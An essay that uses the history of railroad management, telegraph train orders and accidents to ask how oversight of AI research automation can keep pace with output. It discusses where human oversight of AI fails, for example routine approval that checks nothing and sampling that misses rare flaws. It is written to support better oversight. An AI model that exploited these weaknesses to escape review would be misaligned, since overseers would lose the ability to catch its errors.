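# Has oversight caught up with new technologies? Evidence from railroads, telegraphy and corporate administration, and what it implies for AI

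## What would it mean for oversight to catch up with a technology?

In the nineteenth century, steam-powered railroads and factories began to move and process goods faster than anyone could manage them. Trains collided, freight cars went missing for months, and firms lost track of their shipments. In *The Control Revolution*, the communications scholar James Beniger (1986) traced these problems to the speed, volume and complexity that steam had added to industrial processes, and argued that modern bureaucracy, telegraphy and systematic record-keeping developed in response. His argument is newly relevant because AI systems now write code and run experiments faster than people can review them. Whether it is reassuring depends on what we mean by control and how we would know it had returned.

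Before steam, goods moved at the speed of wind, water or animals, "rarely more than a few miles per hour" (Beniger, quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1986). A merchant could keep up with that pace using letters and ledgers. Steam multiplied the flow of goods, but the means of tracking them and sending instructions improved more slowly. Beniger called the resulting period a crisis of control, in which innovations in communication and information processing lagged behind innovations in energy and its uses. The immediate response was to hire administrators, and the longer-term response was new communication technologies.

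The adjustment took most of a century. According to a 1995 review of the book by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, it began with the railroads of the 1830s, intensified after 1880 and had produced a mature system by about 1920. Much of that system consisted of procedures, such as printed forms, standardization and regular record-keeping. It also took a great deal of labor. The share of American workers who handled information rose from 6.5 percent in 1880 to 24.5 percent in 1930, according to Shalizi's *The Information Society and the Information Economy* (1997). This share is only a loose guide to oversight, since information work in Beniger's sense includes advertising as well as the checking of accounts. Still, the increase suggests that control returned partly because employers paid many more people to supply it.

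Beniger's evidence is almost entirely American. In *The social and technological origins of the information society* (2005), Weller and Bawden found two railway crises in England, one of communication and one of organization. The distinction matters because a company can send messages quickly and still have nobody responsible for acting on them.

Beniger's main concern was whether industrial processes could run at all. But a railroad can run profitably while killing its workers at a steady rate, so we need narrower terms than his to ask whether oversight caught up.

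### Demand, capacity and the gap between them

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) supplies most of the definitions used here. It covers AI research and development, the work of devising, running and interpreting the experiments behind new AI systems, but its definitions fit a railroad equally well. An actor has oversight of a process to the extent that the actor understands it and exercises informed control over it, for instance by reviewing its output for errors. Both understanding and control are necessary. A superintendent who knows that two trains are approaching each other on one track, but cannot reach either crew, understands the process without controlling it.

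Oversight demand is how much checking a process needs, given its volume, error rate and stakes. Oversight capacity is the people, skills, records and tools available for checking. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it receives.

The definition of the gap does not include capacity. Chan and colleagues stress that capacity does not turn directly into oversight, because an organization may skip checks to save money or time, or out of negligence. This may be hard for outsiders to detect, since the outward forms of checking often remain. For example, requiring a person to approve every output of an AI system "supplies no oversight at all" if approval becomes routine, according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*,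 similarly argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. The opposite failure occurs when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to prevent it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that such arrangements create an illusion of human control.

Researchers have long worried that AI would produce work too difficult for people to understand. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of that work to overwhelm human reviewers well before that happens. Railroads had a similar problem. Any competent manager could understand the movement of one train, but running many trains at once over long distances caused trouble.

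Nobody can state the demand for oversight in absolute terms, because checking costs money and slows work, and people differ on how much money and speed they would give up for safety. A railroad's shareholders would have set a different level than its brakemen. Chan and colleagues therefore track changes in demand and leave its absolute level open. Changes are enough for many purposes, as a simple calculation shows.

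### The arithmetic of falling behind

Suppose that one can measure capacity and demand in the same unit, such as hours of skilled review, and that reviewers use all the capacity they have. Then, as long as capacity does not exceed demand:

checked share = oversight capacity ÷ oversight demand

Suppose a process needs 100 hours of review a week and gets all 100. If the need for review then grows by 50 percent a year and review capacity grows by 20 percent, the share of needed review that gets done falls each year to 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or 80 percent, of the previous year's share.

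| Year | Hours needed | Hours available | Checked share | Hours of review missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 150 | 120 | 80% | 30 |
| 2 | 225 | 144 | 64% | 81 |
| 3 | 338 | 173 | 51% | 165 |

The growth rates are invented, but the pattern holds whenever demand for review grows faster than capacity. After three years the organization has 73 percent more reviewing capacity. Its managers could truthfully report record spending on oversight while about half the necessary checking went undone. If reviewers also left 30 percent of their capacity unused, only about 36 percent of the necessary checking would be done.

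Even if demand stopped growing altogether in year three, capacity growing at 20 percent a year would need almost four more years to restore full checking. If demand kept growing at 50 percent a year, capacity would have to grow by 80 percent a year to recover in the same time. Reports that oversight has improved or expanded are therefore of little use without a figure for the growth of whatever it oversees.

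The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every hour of review as equally valuable. Reviewers can check the most dangerous work first, or they can sample. If one output in twenty has a certain flaw, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one example, whether there are a thousand outputs or a million. This is why Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing a sample of AI research contributions to detect systematic failures with modest resources. But sampling is poor protection against rare disasters, such as head-on collisions between trains. If the flaw occurs once in ten thousand outputs, the same sample has less than a 1 percent chance of including it.

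### How a gap can close

The most obvious remedy is to increase the capacity for oversight through more inspectors, better records, faster communication, or tools that let one person check more. The growth of bureaucracy that Beniger describes is one example. Several possibilities that Chan and colleagues raise for AI would also add capacity, including automated monitoring tools and researchers using the time freed by automation to do more checking. They add that companies might instead use that time to build more capable systems, which would increase the demand for oversight again.

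A gap also closes if less review is needed, because the process makes fewer errors, grows more slowly or handles less dangerous work. In the example above, an improvement that halved the need for review in year three would restore full checking at once. But if the growth rates stayed the same, the checked share would fall back to near one half about three years later. Keeping the gap closed would require continuing improvements in reliability or slower growth.

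Finally, people can redesign the work so that it is easier to check, or so that some kinds of error cannot occur. Beniger's theory leaves little room for this. *Image of Control (II)*, an essay on his book, objects that the book equates control with gathering information and acting on it. The control theorist Jan Willems pointed to devices that work differently, such as pressure valves and shock absorbers, which limit what a system can do simply by being attached to it. They work without anyone watching them, although somebody has to install and maintain them. Chan and colleagues use a milder example, programming languages, as an analogy. Programmers who moved from a processor's elementary instructions to higher-level languages could write more complicated software that still behaved roughly as they intended.

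### Whose oversight?

Company control is a firm's oversight of its own operations. Public oversight is oversight of the firm by government, courts or other outsiders with legal powers. A company that loses freight cars loses money, so it has its own reasons to find them. It has weaker reasons to prevent injuries it does not pay for, or to reveal that it charges some customers more than others. Company control can therefore improve a great deal while harm to other people continues.

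Public oversight of a hospital's AI begins when someone the hospital does not employ can demand its records and compel a change. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of human oversight for AI. People working in real time correct or stop individual outputs, others study patterns over weeks and redesign the system, and compliance staff enforce laws and contracts. A hospital could employ all of these people itself, so having all three layers does not make the oversight public.

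Oversight within a company and oversight from outside can support each other. An outside inspector usually depends on records the company keeps, and a company may keep better records because an inspector will read them. But the two can catch up with a technology at very different times, so it would be a mistake to date the recovery of control by whichever catches up first.

### Three delays

The time that oversight takes to catch up has three parts, and they call for different responses.

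The recognition delay runs from a technology's first wide use to general agreement that it lacks adequate control. A first warning does not end the delay, because one observer can see a danger long before agreement is broad enough to produce a ban. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust had injured people who breathed it. The British government did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998, as the European Environment Agency recounts in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001).

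The invention delay is the time from general agreement to a workable remedy. It may be zero if someone has already devised the remedy elsewhere. The adoption delay is the time from a workable remedy to its general use, meaning use across most of the industry and not only by its best firms.

Compensation for workplace accidents shows why the separation is useful. Germany had a working system of insurance for injured workers by 1884. No American state had a general compensation law in force before 1910, but thirteen had one by 1913, and all but six of the 48 did by the start of 1922. For most of that time Americans had the invention but lacked agreement, and then legislation, and more research into compensation schemes would have done little to speed up either.

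Long adoption delays are common even for technologies that people want. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, though newer technologies spread faster. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the approach to 31 technologies and estimated an average lag of 41 years. These averages cover technologies in general across rich and poor countries, so they do not predict how long a safety rule will take to spread within one industry. But they are a reason not to assume that a remedy will spread quickly just because it is good.

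Measuring any of these delays involves judgment, because wide use and general agreement both develop gradually and historians could defend start or end dates several years apart. The estimates can therefore distinguish a delay of five years from one of forty, but not a delay of ten years from one of twelve.

### What counts as catching up

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. This standard needs care, because harm can fall for reasons unrelated to oversight, such as a recession that reduces train travel. Counting inspectors or rules would be the easiest test, but it only measures capacity.

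Oversight has caught up if people with the power to correct a process routinely do the checking it needs at its current scale, or if a redesign has made that checking unnecessary. As a result, harm relative to use, such as deaths per million miles of train travel, should fall substantially and stay down as use grows. The remedy should be in general use, and should protect the people who were being harmed as well as the company's revenue. Oversight can meet this standard even after fifty years, but the delay and the harm done in the meantime need to be assessed separately, and may be too great for the case to be a good model.

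Oversight is a partial success when some of this is true. A company may regain control of its schedules while its workers remain in danger, or the leading firms may adopt a remedy that the rest ignore. Harm per mile may fall while growing traffic pushes total deaths up. A gap that closes and later reopens also counts as partial success. The sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a material change and society's adjustment to it. According to the memorial essay *William Fielding Ogburn*, he held that continual technical change would produce new lags as old ones disappeared.

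Oversight has failed to catch up over a given period if the gap keeps widening or serious harm continues at much the same rate. This includes cases where a workable remedy exists but most of the industry does not use it, and cases where inspectors never use their legal powers.

The same standard applies to AI, but the evidence has to be different where the technology is too new for a long record of harm. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track what proportion of AI-written code and analysis turns out to be defective, broken down by how much oversight each piece received. If defects that escape review became rarer while output grew, that would be evidence that oversight was catching up. A rising number of approvals would be evidence only if the approvers understood what they were approving and could have refused.

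## How did railroad companies regain control of their own trains?

Most early American railroads ran trains in both directions on a single track. Two trains could pass only where one could wait on a siding, a short stretch of parallel track. The company had to plan where each pair of trains would meet, and if one ran late, someone had to decide how long the other should wait.

On a short line the superintendent could make that decision in person. Daniel McCallum, who ran the New York and Erie Railroad in the mid-1850s, explained why in an 1856 report to its stockholders, excerpted in Quotewise's *Daniel McCallum*. The superintendent of a fifty-mile road could spend all his time on the line, knew every employee and could settle problems as they came up, so even a poor system might do well enough. But McCallum thought any system suited to a short road would be "entirely inadequate" for a long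 one.

The number of meetings between trains gives some idea of why. Suppose trains leave both ends of a line at even intervals around the clock. Ignoring stops:

meetings per day = 2 × (daily departures from each end)² × length ÷ (speed × 24)

With six departures from each end and a speed of 15 miles an hour, trains on a fifty-mile line meet about ten times a day. On a 450-mile line, roughly the length of the Erie, they meet 90 times a day. Doubling the departures raises that to 360, and the superintendent can still be in only one place at a time. Each run also takes 30 hours instead of a little over three, so a delay one morning can upset meetings the following day.

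### The collision at Chester

The Western Railroad was one of the first American companies to outgrow personal supervision. Its line would run 156 miles from Worcester, Massachusetts, to the Hudson River opposite Albany. It finished the Massachusetts part on October 4, 1841. The next day, two passenger trains collided at full speed on the single track at Chester. According to George Bliss's *Historical Memoir of the Western Railroad* (1863), the collision killed a conductor and a child and fractured other passengers' limbs. The business historian Alfred Chandler, in *The Visible Hand* (1977), put the number of injured at seventeen.

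The company's printed rules should have prevented this collision. The eastbound train was fifty minutes late at Chester village, and the rules required its conductor, Warren, to wait there for the westbound train. Warren continued at high speed and died in the collision. The chief engineer had also issued a special order that if Warren's train ran late, it was to wait an hour at Pittsfield and stay an hour behind schedule for the rest of the trip. He gave the order to Lee, the conductor of that morning's westbound train, to hand to Warren. The two conductors met at Pittsfield, but Lee did not hand it over.

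So the Western had a sound rule and an officer who had foreseen the danger, but no way to make sure the crew acted on either. Bliss was the company's general agent at the time, and his memoir defends its officers, but these details reflect poorly on them. Four employees also died in December 1840, when a train of empty cars ran out of control down a slope at Springfield and broke through the wall of the engine house. In February 1842 an engineer and a fireman died when their train left the track at Richmond, for reasons nobody could establish.

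A committee of directors investigated the Chester collision and asked three citizens to hear the evidence and report the facts. A state legislative committee that looked into the railroad's accidents in 1842 received the citizens' report and declined to blame the directors.

By then the company had reorganized, a change Chandler dated to a report of November 30, 1841, eight weeks after the collision. The Western split its line into three divisions and named managers responsible for the trains, track and machinery on each. It set a fixed timetable and gave conductors written instructions for delays. *The Industrial Revolution and the Crisis of Control* (2008), a summary of Beniger's account, adds that the company synchronized watches and standardized how employees collected and passed on information.

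The Western had in effect split its 156-mile road into three short ones, averaging 52 miles each, about the length that McCallum later thought a superintendent could manage in person. Coordination between divisions then depended on the timetable and the rules, so everyone's watch had to show the same time.

Supervision at the top of the company was slower to improve. When Bliss gave up the presidency in 1846, he complained that for some years no more than two of the nine directors had lived within about forty miles of any part of the line. He wanted the president to live on the line and have no other job. The new discipline on the trains also did little to protect the company's money. A committee of directors examined the cashier's books in December 1847 and marked them correct. In 1850 the company discovered that the cashier, Addison Ware, had been misusing its funds.

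The Western's methods did not quickly make other railroads safe. In August 1853 two trains of the Providence and Worcester Railroad collided head-on at Valley Falls, Rhode Island, killing fourteen people. The timetable required the southbound conductor to have five minutes to clear the single track. He set off with four, according to a watch that was two minutes slow. The coroner's inquest blamed him, but it also blamed the company for giving an inexperienced man one of its most difficult trains and for not checking that its conductors had reliable watches. It also condemned separating trains by timetable alone. The company had been hesitating to spend more than half a million dollars on a second track, but began building one soon afterward. A second track keeps opposing trains on separate lines, so crews face far fewer decisions about whether to proceed or wait, but few companies could afford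 to add one along a line of several hundred miles.

### McCallum's Erie

The Erie ran from the Hudson River to Lake Erie, about three times as far as the Western. When McCallum became its general superintendent in 1854, long railroads cost more per mile to operate than short ones, even though they could spread their fixed expenses over more traffic. McCallum attributed the difference to the quality of each company's system of management, not to length itself. He said that large roads failed because they lacked a system that was properly designed and "vigilantly enforced."

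McCallum's diagnosis was plausible, but he did not prove it. Long roads also differed from short ones in terrain and in the kind of traffic they carried. He admitted that he had no precedent to rely on, and that any plan would need amendment and time before its value was clear.

His report laid down six principles, which Chandler quoted and *A proper division of responsibilities* excerpts. In paraphrase:

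1. Divide responsibilities properly.
2. Give each officer enough power to carry out his responsibilities, so that they are real.
3. Have the means of knowing whether he carries them out faithfully.
4. Report every failure of duty promptly, so that someone can correct it at once.
5. Gather this information through daily reports and checks that neither embarrass the principal officers nor weaken their influence over subordinates.
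6. Design the whole system so that the general superintendent can detect errors immediately and can tell who made them.

Like Chan and colleagues' definition of oversight, these principles require both understanding and control. The fifth addresses a problem in any layered organization. If the general superintendent learns about a careless brakeman and corrects him directly, the brakeman's foreman loses authority. McCallum therefore insisted that employees take orders only from their immediate superiors, although information could travel all the way up the company.

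McCallum and an associate, G. H. Henshaw, drew the company's organization as a branching tree in *New York and Erie Railroad diagram representing a plan of organization* (1855), with a table counting the employees of each class. Chandler considered it one of the earliest organization charts in American business. The board of directors and the president are at the base, and authority passes from them to the general superintendent. The railroad's lines branch out from his office, each under a division superintendent, and the station agents, train crews and track gangs branch off these lines.

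Within their own territory, the division superintendents could do almost anything the general superintendent could, except in a few matters that the company ran centrally: tickets, freight business, wood for fuel, the telegraph, and repairs to engines and cars. A conductor with a problem could therefore get a decision from someone a few dozen miles away. The general superintendent's main job was to find out whether those decisions were good, and he needed reports to do that.

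### Tracing a late freight car

The most frequent reports came hourly by telegraph and gave the position of all passenger trains and the principal freight trains. If a passenger train reached a station more than ten minutes late, or a freight train more than half an hour late, its conductor had to explain the cause to the telegraph operator, who relayed it to headquarters. Clerks entered everything on a large table, from which the general superintendent could see the state of traffic on every division. The limits on lateness directed his attention to the trains most likely to cause trouble. Historians dispute how far the telegraph itself made railroads safe.

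Chandler considered the daily reports the real basis of the system. Conductors, station agents and engineers each submitted one, and because they had often handled the same trains and cars, a clerk could compare their accounts. McCallum wanted the head of operations to have a "complete daily history of details in all their minutiae." The monthly reports summarized costs and performance so that manager could compare divisions.

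An invented example shows how these worked together. A car of flour leaves Dunkirk, on Lake Erie, for New York. Partway along, the crew notices an overheated axle and leaves the car on a siding, which makes the train forty minutes late at its next station. That is past the limit for freight, so the conductor has to explain the delay to the operator. Within the hour, the general superintendent knows why the train is late and can see which other trains it may hold up.

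The clerk has no reason to think about the car until Tuesday, when the conductor's daily report lists it as left on the siding and the local station agent's report should list it as received. If only one report mentions the car, it may be missing, and the clerk knows to ask the conductor and the agent. If both mention it but the agent's reports for Wednesday and Thursday don't show it leaving, the agent has probably forgotten it, and the division superintendent can tell him to have it repaired. Without daily reports, the company might have learned of the problem only when the flour's owner complained.

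A single car doesn't stand out in the monthly totals. But if one division keeps leaving cars on sidings, or spends more on repairs per mile than its neighbors, the general superintendent can ask its superintendent why. McCallum expected these comparisons to show the "relative ability and fitness" of his officers and to encourage them to compete.

Railroads needed the comparisons partly because profits were a poor guide to how well a line was managed. McCallum conceded that railroads paid dividends without such supervision, and explained that a sufficiently lucrative business could survive very loose management. Investors could not tell from the dividend alone whether a company had control of its trains.

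### Strikes, surveillance and doubts

The Erie's locomotive engineers went on strike over McCallum's rules in 1854. One grievance was a rule that held an engineer responsible if his train ran off the track at a wrongly set switch, although setting the switch was another man's job. If the rule worked that way, it violated McCallum's own principle that responsibility should come with the power to carry it out. A longer strike began in 1856, and McCallum resigned the following year. He acknowledged that a respectable number of directors held views on discipline "somewhat at variance with my own."

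*The Chandlerian Panopticon*, a paper on American railroads between 1850 and 1890, argues that the companies watched their managers as well as their workers, and that this gave managers a reason to press harder on the men below them. The Erie's monthly comparisons fit this description. A division superintendent who knew that headquarters would compare his costs with his neighbors' could lower them by cutting waste or by pushing his crews to work longer or faster, and headquarters could not tell which he had done from the cost figures alone.

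The system may also not have worked well. In July 1864 a telegraph operator at Lackawaxen, Pennsylvania, told the conductor of an Erie coal train that the track was clear when an eighteen-car train carrying about 850 Confederate prisoners was coming the other way. The trains collided, killing about 60 prisoners and several railroad employees, according to an account by the railroad commissioner Charles Francis Adams on the Catskill Archive. The company could identify the man who had made the mistake, as McCallum had intended, but it had no second check to stop the trains.

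The Erie's finances also do not show whether McCallum's methods worked. The company went bankrupt in 1859, after a financial panic and years of heavy debt. Good management of trains could not by itself rescue a company with too much debt, so the bankruptcy does not show that his methods failed, but it does mean that nobody can cite the company's prosperity as proof that they worked.

News of the methods spread faster than their use. Henry Varnum Poor, who edited the *American Railroad Journal*, publicized McCallum's work, and Vose's manual for engineers, *Handbook of Railroad Construction* (1857), included a section on the Erie in its chapter on management. The Pennsylvania Railroad developed a similar structure in the later 1850s, and other large companies followed. Chandler argues more broadly that railroads became the first modern managerial firms, run by a hierarchy of salaried officers,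 because they could not otherwise move so much traffic safely and regularly. But his evidence comes mainly from leading companies like these, which were unusual.

New York State had 88 railroad corporations and 3,576 miles of track in 1858, according to Scientific American's *Railroad Management* (1858). That is an average of about 41 miles per company, less than the fifty miles McCallum considered manageable in person. Since the Erie and a few other large companies owned much of the track, the typical company must have been smaller still. Most railroads could reasonably have decided they did not need his system. But the railroads that did need it were growing. Morris's *Railroad Administration* (1910) describes the combined Union Pacific and Southern Pacific systems as employing some 80,000 people under a single headquarters.

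### Common time and common rules

A company that controlled its own trains still had trouble when they included other companies' cars. An early example is the 1840 runaway at Springfield, which the legislative committee blamed on a shortage of brakes on the freight cars. Some of the cars belonged to the neighboring Worcester company, which had fitted no brakes to its freight cars. The Western had put brakes on its own cars by early 1842, but it had no authority over those of other companies.

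Clocks caused a similar problem. Each railroad ran on the time of some city along its route, so two companies that shared a station might keep times several minutes apart. After the Valley Falls collision, New England's railroads had to adopt a coordinated time. Elsewhere the confusion lasted for another thirty years, with about fifty railroad times in use across the country by the early 1880s. On November 18, 1883, the American and Canadian companies switched together to hourly time zones. The companies arranged this themselves, through a body called the General Time Convention, and Congress did not write the zones into law until 1918.

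The same convention turned next to operating rules. Until then, the same signal could mean different things on different railroads, which was dangerous for crews who changed employers or ran over another company's tracks. In 1887 the convention adopted a Standard Code that set out common signals, common rules for which train should give way, and common forms for train orders, the written instructions that changed where or when trains could run. Companies were free to ignore the code and often kept local variations, so it probably did not come into general use until a few years later.

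### Timing the recovery of company control

American railroads were in wide use by the mid-1830s, and the first fatal head-on collision killed three people at Suffolk, Virginia, in 1837. It is less clear when railroad managers generally agreed that they had a problem. The Western's directors did by October 1841, but the wrecks of 1853 and 1854 are a better marker for the industry as a whole. Less than a year after Valley Falls, a collision between excursion trains near Baltimore killed at least thirty people, and McCallum took over the Erie the same year. By this dating, the recognition delay was a little under twenty years.

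The invention delay, the time the industry waited for a workable remedy, was short, between zero and about three years. The Western devised divisions, fixed timetables and named responsibility in eight weeks, more than a decade before the industry as a whole had taken up the problem. A version fit for a railroad three times as long existed by 1856 at the latest.

Adoption took much longer. The Standard Code came 31 years after McCallum's report and 46 years after the Western's reorganization. But many of the largest companies had divisions and regular reports within ten or fifteen years of McCallum's report. They had the most to gain, since they lost money whenever they lost track of a train. Common rules took longer because no company could adopt them alone.

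These dates concern only company control. A brakeman in 1887 might work for a railroad with excellent reports and still climb along the roofs of moving cars to set the brakes by hand.

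## Did the telegraph close the gap on the railroads?

The electric telegraph, which Samuel Morse demonstrated between Washington and Baltimore in May 1844, carried messages faster than any train. Someone in a central office could therefore learn of a delay and change the plan before two trains met.

Chandler believed that American railroads and the telegraph developed together, and that large companies could not have managed their traffic without the telegraph. In *Iron Horses Versus Lightning Wires*, the historian Benjamin Schwantes disputes Chandler's claim that the two "marched across the continent in unison." He argues that managers resisted using the telegraph to oversee their trains until decades after the Civil War, even on progressive lines such as the Erie and the Pennsylvania. According to Johns Hopkins University Press's (2019) summary of his book *The Train and the Telegraph*,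 war, safety regulation and financial need gradually pushed the two wary industries together.

If Chandler was right, oversight of the railroads grew about as fast as the tools for it became available, but Schwantes's account implies that the telegraph existed for a generation or more before most companies made full use of it.

### Managers who preferred the timetable

The best-known early train order is consistent with either view. In the fall of 1851 Charles Minot, McCallum's predecessor as superintendent of the Erie, was on a westbound train at Turner, New York, waiting for an eastbound train from Goshen, fourteen miles away. He telegraphed Goshen, learned that the other train had not left, and ordered the operator there to hold it. He gave his own engineer, Isaac Lewis, a written order to proceed. According to the conductor's recollections, retold in RailsWest's *Telegraph Enables More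 Flexible Train Order Operation*, Lewis refused twice because the order broke the rules he worked under, then moved to the last seat of the last car, and Minot drove the train to Goshen himself.

*The First Telegraphic Train Order in the United States* (Hayes, 1929) instead credits a railroad in Vermont in 1852. Whoever was first, Lewis's objection was reasonable, because his life depended on a stranger fourteen miles away stopping a train, and he could not check that the man had done it.

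RailsWest adds that railroads throughout the country adopted the telegraph within a few years. Schwantes, in *Disinterest and Distrust*, describes much slower adoption. In the late 1840s and 1850s, companies including the Pennsylvania and the Illinois Central let telegraph promoters string wires beside their tracks, but railroads generally used them only for occasional business messages. Managers considered the telegraph expensive and unreliable, and thought a strict timetable, with a fixed time interval between trains going the same way, was safe and efficient enough.

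This was probably a sound judgment for the many short lines. It is harder to defend for the long ones, especially after the Valley Falls inquest of 1853 condemned reliance on the timetable alone. British companies had also shown an alternative. The Yarmouth and Norwich Railway, a single-track line that opened in the same month as Morse's demonstration, used telegraph instruments at its stations to control trains. But British lines were shorter and busier, so each mile of wire served more trains.

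During the Civil War, the disagreement existed within one organization, the Union's military railroads. McCallum, who ran them, wanted to supervise trains and change their movements by telegraph. Herman Haupt, McCallum's assistant according to Pfeiffer's *Working Magic with Cornstalks and Beanpoles* (2011), preferred to be out in the field. Schwantes reports in *At War With Time and Space* that Haupt scoffed at McCallum's methods and ran his trains to strict timetables.

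Haupt had practical reasons for keeping to the schedule. He held that military railroads had failed to deliver even a fifth of their capacity when their managers departed from it. Quartermasters, surgeons and paymasters all demanded trains at once, each without regard to the others. A fixed timetable may have made it easier to refuse them, and it still worked when the telegraph was down. McCallum's practice nevertheless prevailed, and younger managers took it into civilian railroads after the war. The Army's preference for it doesn't show that it led to fewer collisions.

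Schwantes writes in one account that the war finally created lasting bonds between railroads and the telegraph, and in another that managers resisted for decades afterward. Both can be true if companies accepted the telegraph before they had worked out how to use it. By the 1870s, many companies relied on the timetable and rulebook for ordinary traffic and had a dispatcher telegraph the exceptions, but each company had its own wording and procedures. The Pennsylvania's Telegraph Committee was still bringing order to the company's communications in the last years of the century.

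Chandler's claim therefore holds up fairly well for the wires themselves and for reports such as those McCallum collected hourly on the Erie. It is weaker for the control of trains, because knowing where a train was did not give a company a safe way to change the train's orders.

### Moving a meeting point

The procedure that eventually became standard owed much to J. A. Anderson, a division superintendent on the Pennsylvania Railroad. His *The Train Wire*, published in 1883 and revised in 1891, explained how to send a train order and what could go wrong at each stage. The committee that drafted the telegraph rules in the Standard Code of 1887 drew heavily on his work.

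An invented example shows how the rules worked. Alder, Birch and Cedar are stations twenty minutes apart on a single track. Train No. 1 runs from Alder toward Cedar, No. 2 runs the other way, and the timetable has them meet at Cedar at 2:00. No. 1 is the superior train, so No. 2 must keep out of its way. If No. 1 is forty minutes late, No. 2 has to wait at Cedar until 2:40 unless the dispatcher moves the meeting to Birch. Both trains can be at Birch at 2:20, which saves No. 2 forty minutes without delaying No. 1 further.

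The change is dangerous because No. 1 normally has the right to run all the way to Cedar. If its crew does not hear of the new plan, the train could pass Birch and meet No. 2 head-on.

Under an older method, the dispatcher wrote two different messages. One told No. 1 not to pass Birch until No. 2 arrived, and the other told No. 2 to run to Birch regardless of No. 1. A tired dispatcher could name Birch in one and Cedar in the other. Anderson's duplicate order replaced these with a single message for both trains: "No. 1 and No. 2 will meet at Birch." This kept the dispatcher from giving the two crews different meeting points, although he could still choose a bad one.

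The order then went through these steps:

1. The dispatcher's office calls Alder and Cedar and sends the order to both at once. It begins with the number 31, which means that the crew must sign for it. Each operator makes sure that his signal is at red, so that the train will stop.
2. The operators write the order down as they hear it, using carbon paper to make copies for the conductor, the engineer and the office at one writing. When operators had written each copy separately, the copies could differ.
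3. Alder reads the order back from the written page, then Cedar does the same, and each listens to the other. Anderson knew of an operator who heard a meeting place correctly, wrote down the wrong one, and then repeated the right one back. Reading from the page guards against this, and a second listener may notice a mistake that the first has missed.
4. The dispatcher's office compares every word with the original and replies "O K." Each station acknowledges the reply. From then on each operator must hold his train, and the dispatcher can plan on that basis.
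5. When a train arrives, its conductor signs the operator's copy. He and the engineer each read the order aloud, because a crew in a hurry might otherwise glance at it and misunderstand. Companies could choose whether to make the engineer sign too. Anderson thought they should, although fetching him from the front of a long train took time.
6. The operator telegraphs the signatures to the dispatcher, which confirms that the order has reached the right train. The dispatcher replies "complete," and only then may the crew act on the order.

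The sequence protected No. 1 first, because the dispatcher could not give "complete" to No. 2 until Alder had acknowledged the "O K" for No. 1. If the line failed before a station acknowledged the "O K," the order had no effect there and the train followed the timetable. If the line failed afterward, the train had to wait until the operator could reach the dispatcher again.

Anderson designed all this for ordinary workers. Many operators were young and poorly paid, and he wanted to make their work "as nearly automatic or mechanical as possible." He also worried that routine could cause accidents, for instance if an operator cleared the signal out of habit while holding an order for the approaching train. So he recommended keeping the orders in a rack on a small spring-loaded door over the signal handle. The operator could not reach the handle without opening the door and seeing the orders.

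Superintendents who had switched to duplicate orders told Anderson that they needed a third less telegraphing. One dispatcher visiting an office that used them was surprised at how little the staff seemed to have on their minds. Anderson, who advocated duplicate orders, collected these testimonials, and they include no accident rates. The reasoning behind duplicate orders is stronger than the testimonials, because a single message sent to both trains cannot give them different meeting places.

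Few railroads used duplicate orders in 1883. By 1891, according to the introduction to Anderson's second edition, companies had adopted the Standard Code on 70,000 miles of railroad. The national network was then more than 160,000 miles long, so despite its rapid spread, the code still covered less than half of it.

### Errors that got through

Anderson wanted the crew of the superior train to sign before the other train moved, but the code compromised by requiring this only "whenever practicable." In the example, No. 2 might leave Cedar while No. 1 was still on its way to Alder, and both crews' safety would then depend on the Alder operator and his signal. Anderson conceded that it would be better to have every signature first, but this would take far more telegraph offices than most railroads could afford and cause delays that their customers would not accept. Some companies saved still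 more time with a "19" order, which the operator could deliver without sending back any signatures, sometimes to a train that was still moving.

Some railroads tried to remove the risk with an extra order telling the superior train's crew in advance where to stop for instructions. Some railroad officers supported this because if one safeguard failed, the other would remain. Others replied that an operator who knew about the advance order might watch his signal less carefully while the crew relied on him, so both safeguards could fail together. Anderson thought the idea was worth trying, but only where a company could use it without exception.

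A wrong train number led to the collision on the Boston and Maine Railroad near Canaan, New Hampshire, on September 15, 1907. Two expresses were heading south that night, No. 30 from Quebec, followed by No. 34 from Montreal. According to the records of James Browley, the dispatcher in Concord, he sent an order that No. 34 would run an hour and ten minutes late. John Greeley, the operator at Canaan, wrote down No. 30 instead. The crew of a northbound freight train concluded that they had plenty of time to reach the siding at West Canaan, four and a half miles away.

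Moments after they left, Browley called Canaan about a broken light and learned that the freight had gone, according to the New England Historical Society's *The Worst Train Wreck in New Hampshire History*. The trains collided in fog at 4:26 a.m. The express's baggage car crashed through the passenger coach behind it, and 26 passengers died.

The Historical Society blames Browley for sending the wrong number. The state's railroad commissioners were less certain. They thought it more likely than not that Browley, who had recently handled another order for No. 30, still had that number in mind, sent it by mistake and failed to notice when Greeley read it back. Even if Greeley had made the original error, Browley should have caught it. A later history of the wreck blames Greeley.

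In the commissioners' account, the read-back failed because the man checking the message had made the mistake himself. Someone who believes he sent "30" hears "30" in the read-back and is satisfied. Operators at other stations would not have shared his assumption, which is why the rules called for sending an order to every station at once. Browley should have sent this order to three stations together, but he delayed sending it to Canaan. The commissioners also faulted him for not trying to have the express stopped at Enfield once he knew where the trains were.

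The type of order mattered too. Browley's order reported a train's delay and left the freight crew to work out how far they could safely go. Anderson had advised dispatchers to prefer orders that named a meeting place. If Browley had ordered the freight and the Quebec express to meet at West Canaan, both crews would have carried the same instruction, and the express would have had to wait there.

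Afterward, the company renumbered the two expresses 4 and 6, which were harder to confuse. In 1909 the Montreal express ran into the back of the Quebec express in the same area, killing three people. The commissioners recommended automatic block signals, which respond to a train on the track and so could protect it even when a dispatcher no longer knew where it was. The railroad installed them the next year.

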